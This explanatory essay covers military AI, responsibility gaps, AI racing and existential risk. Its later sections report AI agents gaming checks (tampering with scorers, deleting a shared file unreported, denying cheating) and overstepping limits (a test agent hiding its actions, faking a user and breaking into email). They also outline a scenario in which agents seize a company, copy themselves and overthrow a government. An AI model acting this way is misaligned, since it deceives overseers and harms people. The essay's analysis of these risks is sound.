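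Pope Leo XIV (2026) defends the moral claim in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address he gave at the Vatican on 30 October. He said that machines are tools, not persons, and rejected proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personhood. He warned that this would leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity", in the English version quoted by Silverman (2026) in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*. A family that lost someone to an AI weapon might then have to sue a program that has no conscience to appeal to and possibly no money to pay them.

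Leo XIV's encyclical extends responsibility beyond the soldier who launches a weapon to those who design, train, authorise and employ the technology, according to the National Catholic Reporter. He also thinks that a tool can be uncontrollable. JURIST's *Pope Leo XIV urges regulation of AI weapons* (2026) quotes his warning about weapons "practically beyond human reach to govern effectively". So a person can believe that only people are responsible and also fear that people will lose control of their weapons.

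In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft would sometimes choose badly, and a system that learns can do things they never programmed. The commander sent the aircraft, but the more it chooses for itself, the less the commander's orders determine what it does. Sparrow accepted that machines can't be responsible, and punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it can't suffer. He concluded that nobody could fairly be held responsible, and that armies should not use such weapons because a just war requires somebody to answer for each wrongful death. Philosophers call this problem a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004.

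The argument applies only to a weapon with a good deal of freedom. Sparrow says the Zaporizhzhia drone had little freedom, so the people who aimed it at a petrol station are plainly responsible. He also says it is hard to get too worried about an anti-tank mine that can tell a tank from a tractor, though it too makes a kind of choice.

Critics have tried to close the gap in several ways. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior figure could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a weapon does. This would guarantee that somebody was punished, but it might be unfair to punish that person for an act nobody could have foreseen. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared the problem in 2016 to ordinary engineering, where society tolerates a certain rate of failure. Officials are responsible for setting the rate, engineers for meeting it and soldiers for staying within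 the weapon's limits. If they all do their part and someone still dies wrongly, the death is a terrible accident for which nobody is to blame. This works well if engineers can measure the failure rate, but they can't do so reliably for a weapon that will face an enemy's secret software.

A commander who releases a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict can also be blamed for recklessness, and the unpredictability adds to the blame rather than excusing it. This does not completely close the gap in responsibility, since a commander may have had good reasons to trust a weapon that then failed in a new way.

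Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, thinks that nobody has bridged the responsibility gap, despite a large literature. She sees responsibility as a relation between people, in which those who use force answer to those they harm and treat them as human beings. She worries that "responsible AI" has come to mean little more than legal compliance. A general who signed a form accepting all blame would satisfy Champagne and Tonkens, but probably not Schwarz, unless the general also had to face the victims' families.

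The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite failure, in which too much blame falls on the nearest person. In a 2019 paper, she argued that a human operator can serve as a "moral crumple zone", absorbing blame to protect the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, a light on the control panel led the operators to believe that a valve had closed when it had stuck open. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude lost control. All 228 people aboard died. In both cases, Elish thought, accounts that stressed human error understated how the system had made those errors more likely.

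Elish's argument is a serious objection to blaming "the operator" without saying which one. An officer whose approval has become a formality is the easiest person to punish for a mistaken strike, but the commander who demanded 1,000 targets a day had far more power to prevent it. It would be fairer and more useful to assign responsibility according to that power.

### Do warnings about rogue machines excuse today's killing?

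The political complaint is at least as old as the current wave of AI. An essay on Schneier on Security (2023), security expert Bruce Schneier's website, urged people not to dismiss nightmare scenarios outright, but also not to let them "strategically distract from more immediate concerns". Its examples of present harm included racist policing and superpowers automating military interventions.

The complaint sharpened in September 2026, after Altman, Amodei and Musk all urged a slowdown in AI development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid known harms, including those of AI in war. She doesn't claim to know whether the executives believe what they say, but she points out that the people who profit from AI are likely to profit from investment in AI safety too. Ball, in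 *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, describes AI extinction as a story the industry has imposed.

In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic makes the more specific charge that overstating what AI can do has encouraged its use in war. This is plausible, because an officer who has heard that software is nearly superhuman may hesitate to overrule it. But the claim that extinction warnings have had this effect is conjecture, since armies have other reasons to buy AI. Jacobin also introduces its interview with Sparrow by complaining that people forget AI is already killing. That framing is the magazine's, and Sparrow's remarks about the drone don't depend on it.

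Blaming machines can let people escape responsibility. If people had kept believing the rumour that an AI picked the girls' school in Iran, fewer would have asked why an intelligence agency hadn't updated its records.

Several members of the International Scientific Panel on AI, which advises the United Nations, also criticised "apocalyptic" rhetoric that month. According to New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026), however, they mainly wanted a better discussion of the evidence. Joelle Barral said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The journalist Maria Ressa objected to a debate in which either killer robots are coming or nothing matters. Bengio, the panel's co-chair, asked people to separate what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only plausibly extrapolate. He had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so he was hardly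 denying the danger. Barral is an executive at Google DeepMind, which suggests that the industry isn't united behind the story that Ball attributes to it.

A warning can serve the executives' interests and still be true, so their motives can't settle whether it is. In survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether such warnings distract people from immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about the immediate harms. The experiments measured public concern, so they don't show whether ministers or newspaper editors, who have limited time, drop the immediate harms to take up existential risk.

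Some people worry about both the operators and the algorithms. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, warned of existential risk and complained that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). The American left is also divided. Writing in *The Nation*, Futrelle told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation (2026, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*).

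### Preparing for misuse

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend the practical claim most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they expect it to change society over decades, as electricity did. They doubt that developers can make a model impossible to misuse, because harm often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. Email filters and secure browsers are better placed to stop the fraud. More generally, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, so that society can absorb harms nobody predicted.

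Past cyberattacks give this advice some support, because ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the agent-driven attacks the NCSC had seen by November 2026. However, Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, partly because so much of it is secret. Their essay therefore can't show that AI in war is a normal technology.

Their approach transfers to war only in part. A government can arrest a criminal who misuses AI, but usually no one can arrest a government that misuses it. Resilience also suits harms that a society can survive and learn from. A country can prepare for a week without electricity by keeping generators in hospitals, but it can't prepare in the same way for a nuclear exchange.

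It is also hard to agree on what counts as misuse. The Council on Foreign Relations, commenting on the encyclical, cites Ukraine's use of AI with autonomous weapons as legitimate defence against Russian aggression. Even in legitimate defence, though, the software in a Ukrainian drone could fail in the same ways as the software in a Russian one. If two defensive swarms on a border triggered each other to attack, there may be no misuse for a policy to target.

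### Does competition leave states any choice?

Governments often say they would rather not build dangerous systems but must, because their rivals will. If this is true, it matters little who the operators are, since anyone in their position would do the same.

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this reasoning in *Against racing to AGI* to reject it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the best people at every kind of mental work. Supporters of a race believe whoever controls AGI first could dominate everyone else. The table gives the value of each outcome to two states, with our own state's score first. Only the ranking of the scores matters, not their size.

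| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| We race | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing gives us a higher score whatever the rival does (4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, 2 instead of 0 if it races). The rival reasons the same way, so both race and score 2, although both would have scored 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the table leaves out most of the harm racing could do. A state that races spends less time on safety, which makes several disasters more likely, including a takeover by misaligned AI and a preventive war by a frightened rival, and these would hurt the winner too. They also doubt that winning would bring complete domination and argue that a state's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race.

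A small change to the numbers shows how much depends on the shared danger. Suppose that each state that races creates a danger that costs both sides 1.5 points. Our scores become:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 3 | −1.5 |
| We race | 2.5 | −1 |

It is now best to do whatever the rival does. If there is more than a 50% chance that the rival will hold back, we should hold back too. The problem is now mistrust rather than temptation, and inspections and credible promises can reduce mistrust. If the loss from racing were below 1 point, the original dilemma would remain, and if it were above 2, holding back would be best regardless of what the rival does. Much of the disagreement about racing is about the size of this loss, which nobody can measure directly.

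The argument only partly applies to weapons. A drone that picks its own target won't let anyone dominate the world, so a state that falls behind loses less, but the shared danger is smaller too. Competition is also a much better excuse during a war. When Russian jamming cuts the link to a Ukrainian drone, soldiers could die that night if the drone isn't allowed to pick its own target.

States have sometimes given up a weapon before their rivals did. In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Competition did not force the United States to keep them, perhaps because it still had nuclear weapons. A treaty banning biological weapons followed in 1972, but it did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme.

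Even a state that feels compelled to build a weapon can decide how thoroughly to test it and where to use it. Silverman reports that Altman, whose own company faces competitive pressure, has said such pressure shouldn't justify recklessness.

### Swapping the model, then the operator

Experiments could partly settle whether the danger lies with the operators or the algorithms. Researchers could give several AI models the same task and instructions and see whether the amount of harm changes. They could then keep one model and change the people who use it, or the orders those people give. Nobody has published such a test for weapons, but rough equivalents exist for civilian software.

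Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker includes an example of the first part. It measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaging the results for each of 20 models over the same 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

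On the same tasks, cheating rates varied greatly by model, from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Comparing the best and worst of 20 models exaggerates the typical difference, but this gap is too large to dismiss. Rates also differed between models from the same company, as another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs.

This is weak evidence about weapons. The agents were doing office and programming work, with no enemy trying to fool them. A drone that mistakes a bus for a tank has misread an image, which is a different failure from taking a shortcut to a goal. A model that rarely cheats might therefore still recognise tanks badly. The software in a cheap drone is also much simpler than these models.

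The results are more relevant to military cyber agents, whose work is closer to the tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models tested by the UK AI Security Institute cheated on cyber tasks and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that small-scale cheating is a warning about settings with higher stakes. An Anthropic study from August, cited in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives this view some support. In that study, models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

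Instructions also affect how models behave. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. They cheated 33.0% of the time when no rule forbade it, and 8.5% of the time when the instructions listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four cheated more under stricter instructions, though some of those increases may be due to chance because each model made only 23 attempts per set of instructions. Behavior also depends on which state an AI advises. Models have recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons about three times as often for North Korea as for the United States.

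These experiments can show that both the model and the operator matter, but they can't divide the harm between them. Suppose that software proposes 1,000 targets, and that the number of mistaken attacks is

1,000 × *e* × *m*

where *e* is the share of proposals that are wrong and *m* is the share of wrong proposals that reviewers miss. The figures below are invented.

| | Careful reviewers (miss 10%) | Hurried reviewers (miss 50%) |
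|---|---|---|
| Good software (1% wrong) | 1 mistaken attack | 5 |
| Poor software (5% wrong) | 5 | 25 |

Suppose an army with poor software and hurried reviewers makes 25 mistaken attacks. Either better software or better reviewers would prevent 20 of them. Both together would prevent 24, because they would often catch the same mistakes. The 25 attacks therefore can't be divided into those caused by the software and those caused by the reviewers, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided into a part due to its width and a part due to its height. The army can still ask whether it would be cheaper to improve the software or to hire more reviewers.

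Changing the model also changes some of the people involved. Companies decided how to train GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash and when each was good enough to release. These developers usually aren't the operators, but a bad algorithm may still result from a human choice. Someone who says that people are the problem has to decide whether that includes the developers.

### Facts, blame and priorities

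Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Others would remain even if everyone agreed about what had happened.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What would help to settle it | What prevention would involve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does harm depend more on the model or on how people use it? | Fact | Exercises that vary each in turn | Better testing of models, or stricter orders and more reviewers |
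| Would a rival hold back if we did? | Fact, but hard to observe | Inspections and the record of past promises | Agreements, hotlines and rules for encounters |
| Who should answer for a wrongful killing? | Blame | Moral and legal argument | Named people with real power to stop an attack, and compensation for victims |
| Should governments deal first with today's wars or with future rogue systems? | Priorities | Estimates of likelihood, and a judgement about how much future lives count | More money and official attention for whichever comes first |

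Reducing one danger can increase the other. A more reliable weapon makes fewer mistakes, but it also gives leaders more confidence to start a war. If the main danger is a bad government, better algorithms could increase it, as they would with surveillance. Adding a human approver may satisfy those who want somebody to be responsible, but if decisions are still made at the same pace, it mostly adds another person to blame.

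A ban on weapons that target people autonomously would limit what operators may do and keep unreliable software away from some decisions. It would also ease the pressure on states to match their rivals, but only if they believed those rivals were obeying it, which would be hard to check. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, renewed their call for prohibitions in August 2026. They said the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", Silverman reports.

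Preventing further mistakes can also require protecting someone who would otherwise be punished. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, with limited protection from penalties, because investigators learn more when people aren't afraid to speak. An army could offer the same protection to an analyst who approved a wrong target in good faith, but it would make little sense to offer it to a minister who ordered an attack on a petrol station in a city.

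## Could these dangers destroy humanity?

Almost every attack leaves most of humanity alive. An existential catastrophe kills everyone or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. Drone swarms and power cuts alone fall well short of that. A nuclear war could kill billions of people but would probably leave enough survivors to rebuild. A misaligned AI that took over, however, could prevent humanity from recovering.

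Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set out what an argument for existential risk has to show. They published it in October and define three outcomes that would count. In extinction, no human is left alive. In irreversible collapse, people survive but can never restore a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people lose all meaningful influence over their future and any realistic way to regain it, even if they remain healthy and prosperous. In slightly simplified form, they write the overall risk as

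P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

where *Q* is the chance that humanity avoids all three outcomes after a catastrophe. The last term covers a gradual loss of control with no single disaster.

As a made-up example, a 10% chance of catastrophe and a *Q* of 99% would add 0.1% to the existential risk. If *Q* were 90%, it would add 1%. Sienicki and Sienicki estimate none of these quantities, so their paper is useful for checking arguments but not for deciding how worried to be. It does show where arguments tend to skip a step, as writers often give good evidence that a catastrophe could happen but say nothing about *Q*.

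### Drone swarms used for mass killing

*Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) considers whether autonomous weapons could cause even a global catastrophe, defined as at least one million deaths within a few years and across several regions of the world. It concludes that swarms probably couldn't reach that threshold in the near term, whether terrorists or states used them.

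Their reasoning was partly about cost. The physicist Anthony Aguirre had imagined a $100 drone that kills its target half the time. If delivery doubles the price, each death costs $400, and an attack that kills 100,000 people costs $40 million. An American Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads costs about $48.5 million, so a state that already has nuclear weapons would gain little by building a swarm for mass killing. But a state without them might find drones easier to obtain than uranium or plutonium.

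They also doubted that anyone could make enough drones, citing a 2019 forecast that the whole world would buy 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. This part of their argument is now outdated. Ukraine alone reported making more than two million drones in 2024. Most were small, piloted drones for use at the front, but two million drones with Aguirre's success rate could kill a million people. Industry could now probably produce a swarm large enough to cause a global catastrophe, if a government wanted one and could get it to its victims.

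Extinction would be much harder to cause. At one death for every two drones, killing 8.2 billion people would take 16.4 billion drones and about $3.3 trillion, which is more than the world spends on its armed forces in a year. Even if factories made drones as fast as the world now makes smartphones, over a billion a year, making that many would take more than a decade. Meanwhile, people would hide, shoot down drones and bomb the factories, and survivors would become much harder to find as their numbers fell. Maas and colleagues cite the researcher Alexey Turchin, who thinks drone swarms are unlikely ever to be an existential risk, although they could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a long world war.

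Swarms might do more lasting harm if a government used them against its own people. Maas and colleagues list mass repression and genocide among the cases that need more research. Dictators have always depended on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and autonomous weapons would remove that check. But the result would be existential only if the regime controlled the whole world or outlasted every rival, survived its founder's death, and left no route to reform. Tyrannies have usually ended through defeat, revolt or a succession struggle. AI could make each of these less likely, but nobody has shown that it could permanently rule out all of them.

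### A long failure of infrastructure

Suppose a state's cyberweapon, or a self-spreading agent that nobody can remove, cuts off electricity across several continents. Sienicki and Sienicki describe two ways a failure could grow that large. Many power grids might use the same software and fail together because of one flaw. Or one failure could cause others, for example if a blackout shuts down the telephone network that repair crews need. The two can combine, and a country may then be unable to handle problems that it could have managed one at a time.

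A blackout lasting several harvests could kill a large part of humanity. Pumps would stop supplying water, food would rot in warehouses, and factories would stop making the synthetic fertiliser that helps feed roughly half the world's people. But it wouldn't kill everyone. About 700 million people already live without electricity, as everyone did until the late nineteenth century.

For a collapse to become permanent, something would have to keep destroying whatever people repaired. Malware is badly suited to this because it needs electricity. An agent that shut down every grid would soon shut itself down too, unless it kept some power stations running for its own use, and those would show engineers where to look for it. Repair crews could also run simple equipment by hand, with no computer for the agent to infect.

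Sienicki and Sienicki warn against mistaking a slow recovery for a failed one. A society that hasn't rebuilt after fifty years may still do so after a hundred. Anyone who claims a collapse would be permanent has to explain what would stop every later generation from recovering, and there is no good account of how a cyberattack alone could do that.

### Nuclear war and famine

Maas and colleagues think AI is much more likely to contribute to a global catastrophe through nuclear weapons than through drone swarms. They describe six ways in which using AI in, around or against nuclear forces could make escalation more likely. AI would mainly change the probability of a nuclear war, not its effects.

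Most of the deaths would come from hunger. The best-known estimates are from a 2022 *Nature Food* study by the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues. They assumed that burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where rain can't wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, lowering temperatures and causing crops to fail. Xia's team put several amounts of soot into a climate model, used the resulting weather in crop and fishery models, and calculated how many people the remaining food could support.

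In the smallest scenario, India and Pakistan use 100 relatively small warheads, and about 255 million people starve by the end of the second year. If the same two countries fight with larger arsenals, more than two billion people starve. The largest scenario is a war between the United States, Russia and their allies, in which about 4,400 warheads put 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. The explosions kill about 360 million people, and more than five billion starve.

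Xia's team assumed that countries would stop trading food and that farmers wouldn't switch to hardier crops. People would probably adapt better than this in at least some places, but a climate model doesn't include riots, epidemics or further wars.

Scientists also dispute how much soot would get that high. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated fires after a war between India and Pakistan. They found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove it within weeks, with little effect on the climate. Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and others objected that Reisner's team had modelled a suburb with too little to burn. They argued that a crowded city might produce a firestorm, a fire so intense that it creates its own wind. A later study from Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that the amount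 of soot reaching that height depends heavily on how much fuel there is to burn.

Past fires don't settle whether a nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter. The Hiroshima bomb started a firestorm, but the Nagasaki bomb did not. In 2017, sunlight warmed smoke from Canadian wildfires, which rose into the stratosphere and stayed there for months. This supports part of Robock's argument, but the fires put up only about 0.3 million tonnes of smoke, far less than 150 million tonnes of soot.

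Even the worst of these estimates falls short of extinction. If five billion of the world's 8.2 billion people died, about 3.2 billion would survive, roughly the world's population in the early 1960s. That may be too optimistic, because Xia's team used data from 2010, when there were fewer people. If the same share died today, the toll would be more than six billion, leaving fewer than two billion.

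RAND reached a similar conclusion in 2025 using a different method. Michael Vermeer, the lead researcher, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

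They concluded that nuclear war most likely couldn't destroy humanity, even if all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads were launched. People are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach them all. There aren't enough warheads to contaminate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

The table compares these cases. The third column assumes a population of 8.2 billion.

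| Case | Deaths | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's $40 million drone attack | 100,000 | Nearly 8.2 billion |
| Threshold for a global catastrophe in Maas and colleagues | 1 million | Nearly 8.2 billion |
| Famine after a small India–Pakistan nuclear war | 255 million | 7.9 billion |
| Famine after a larger India–Pakistan war | Over 2 billion | About 6 billion |
| Famine after a US–Russia war | Over 5 billion | About 3 billion |
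| RAND's hypothetical disease that kills 99.99% of people | Nearly 8.2 billion | 820,000 |
| Extinction | 8.2 billion | None |

RAND's team thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. By that measure, three billion survivors of a nuclear war would be about a million times more than necessary. But the team deliberately considered only extinction, not the collapse of society, so its conclusion doesn't rule out nuclear war as an existential risk, which depends on whether the survivors could recover.

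There are good reasons to think survivors could rebuild. Xia's team found that Australia and New Zealand would fare much better than most countries after a nuclear war, so some states might keep functioning. Libraries and skilled workers would survive in many places. If the population fell to three billion and then grew by 1% a year, it would be back to 8.2 billion in about a century. European civilisation survived the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, although the population took around two centuries to recover.

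One reason for pessimism about recovery is that nothing this large has ever happened to the whole world at once. The survivors would have less coal and oil within easy reach than the people who first industrialised, though they could salvage metal from the ruins. They might also fight another nuclear war with any remaining warheads. None of this makes recovery impossible. A full nuclear war would probably be the worst event in human history without being an existential catastrophe, but the existential risk is too uncertain to treat as zero.

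In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (October 2026) explain how competition over AI could make such a war more likely. Besides automated launch decisions and preventive attacks, they warn of miscalculation. Inspectors can count missiles, but nobody can reliably measure how capable a rival's AI is, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also wrote *Against racing to AGI*.

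Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a state would go to war to stop a rival's AI project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over work that looked harmless. But Rendall and colleagues also point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis to prevent a shift in power. They also worry about Taiwan because China claims the island, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

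### A misaligned AI that takes over

The "triple risk" consists of being overtaken by a rival, being drawn into a war, and losing control of AI. The third differs from the other dangers because an AI that had taken power could notice people trying to regain it and stop them, whereas soot clears from the sky whatever survivors do. *Q* in the formula above would therefore be much lower than after a war. A takeover could also be existential without killing anyone, if people permanently lost control of their future.

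Vermeer's team listed four things an AI would need to cause extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective and gain control of the physical systems that could bring it about. It would also have to persuade people to help while hiding its plan for long enough, and keep operating after society collapsed, with nobody left to maintain it. The team concluded that an AI lacking any of the four would fail, although somebody might build one that had them all, possibly by accident.

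Rendall and colleagues would dispute the first item, because they think an AI could destroy humanity as a by-product of pursuing some other goal, as in the paper clip story. But such an AI would need even more control over the physical world, since it would have to build on a scale that left no room for people.

Operating without people may be the hardest requirement for an AI to meet. AI runs on chips, and chips depend on mines, factories and power stations that people operate. An AI that killed everyone before machines could replace them would soon stop working, so a system able to plan would have a reason to keep people alive and working until then. Disempowerment would probably come long before extinction, and people might still be able to fight back for a time.

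The two methods that RAND's team couldn't rule out were engineered diseases and extremely potent greenhouse gases. The team judged that designers could probably come close to 100% lethality with a combination of diseases, but an AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. To use the gases, it would have to run a huge industrial programme without inspectors noticing. Neither method uses drones or nuclear warheads, so cyber and military systems would matter more as a means of taking power. Hacking could give an AI money, computers and access to factories. Autonomous weapons could give it an army it wouldn't have to persuade, so each job that armed forces hand over to machines makes a takeover a little easier.

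*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises Paul Christiano's scenario for how an AI takeover might begin. Christiano developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, formerly led AI safety at a US government institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In his scenario, a swarm of AI agents inside a leading company gains control of the company and copies itself to computers outside it. Billions of copies take over the computers that run the internet and then overthrow the US government. The scenario resembles the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but with far more capable agents.

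For this to become permanent, the agents would still have to defeat or win over the remaining governments, including eight with nuclear weapons. They would also have to keep enough electricity and chips for themselves and hold on to power. Governments could respond by cutting off data centres, at great cost. Christiano thinks an AI could make this difficult by recruiting human allies and spreading confusion. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports him saying that people might not know whether AI had caused a crisis or whether a government or a technology company was abusing AI. If a president ordered every data centre to close, many people might take it for a coup.

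### What experts estimate

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Each expert estimated severity only for risks within their expertise.

One of the 24 was the use of AI for cyberattacks and weapons, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from this by 2030 at 21% (95% confidence interval: 15% to 27.5%) if governments and companies carried on as usual, and at 12% with practical, cost-effective precautions. When all the experts named their three greatest concerns, 27% picked this use of AI, more than picked any other risk.

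The estimate of 21% in five years includes events far smaller than human extinction. An event counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or did more than $100 billion of damage, among other criteria. A worm ten times as costly as NotPetya would qualify even if nobody died. The published percentage doesn't separate the risk of mass deaths from the risk of financial damage. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments used a threshold of 800 million deaths, which would still leave nine in ten people alive. Those tournaments produced estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, at least sixty times lower than 21%.

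Estimates of the chance of human extinction vary widely. Saeri and colleagues cite a 2022 tournament in which specialists put the chance of AI causing extinction this century at roughly 3%. "Superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting other events, put it at about 0.4%. The tournament took place before nearly all of the progress that now worries people like Christiano.

### Christiano and the sceptics

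Christiano used to be one of the less alarmed AI safety researchers. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) says he long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. But in September 2026 he warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and said that "Most people could die". In November, he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026).

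He gave numbers a few days later on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if companies raced ahead without precautions. He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down. He was speaking for himself, not the board. His risk estimates are for an AI takeover, which might not lead to extinction, so they aren't directly comparable with the tournament's figures.

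Christiano cites the speed of AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, which produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. He also cites a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent published malicious code to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done, created a fake user to make its request look reasonable, and broke into the maintainer's email. Christiano doubts that developers will know how to prevent such behaviour in stronger systems. He thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

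This is good evidence that AI is improving quickly and that agents will deceive people to finish a task. It is weaker evidence that an AI could defeat a government. The agent was trying to complete its challenge, and nothing in Field's account suggests that it was seeking power. Klare (2026) writes in *How AI Could Kill Us All* that a superintelligent AI will pursue its own interests, and cites the Hugging Face break-in as instructive. That claim goes further than the evidence, because the agents in that case were cheating on a test.

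The sceptics rely more on physical limits. Vermeer says his team's scenarios would be immensely difficult to carry out and couldn't happen by accident. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that states could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI can keep improving itself at an accelerating rate, because good ideas become harder to find and some part of the process always holds up the rest. The mathematical results of 2026 are some evidence against his first reason but weaker evidence against his second, because proving theorems doesn't require manufacturing anything.

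Fearon also questions how anyone can analyse a superintelligence that, by definition, people can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being unlikely, and that nobody could have imagined viruses before modern medicine. That is a fair answer to outright dismissal, but it doesn't show how likely the threat is. RAND's physical arguments have a related weakness, because they apply to the methods the team thought of, and a superintelligence might find others.

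The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Christiano estimates how soon AI could take control, while Vermeer asks how hard it would be to kill everyone. Both could be right, because an AI might take permanent control while billions of people are still alive.

They disagree more directly about what to do. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. Otherwise, he fears, a rival that hasn't slowed down might steal the methods of a company that slowed down for safety. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development over such an uncertain danger, because people would lose the benefits. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety.
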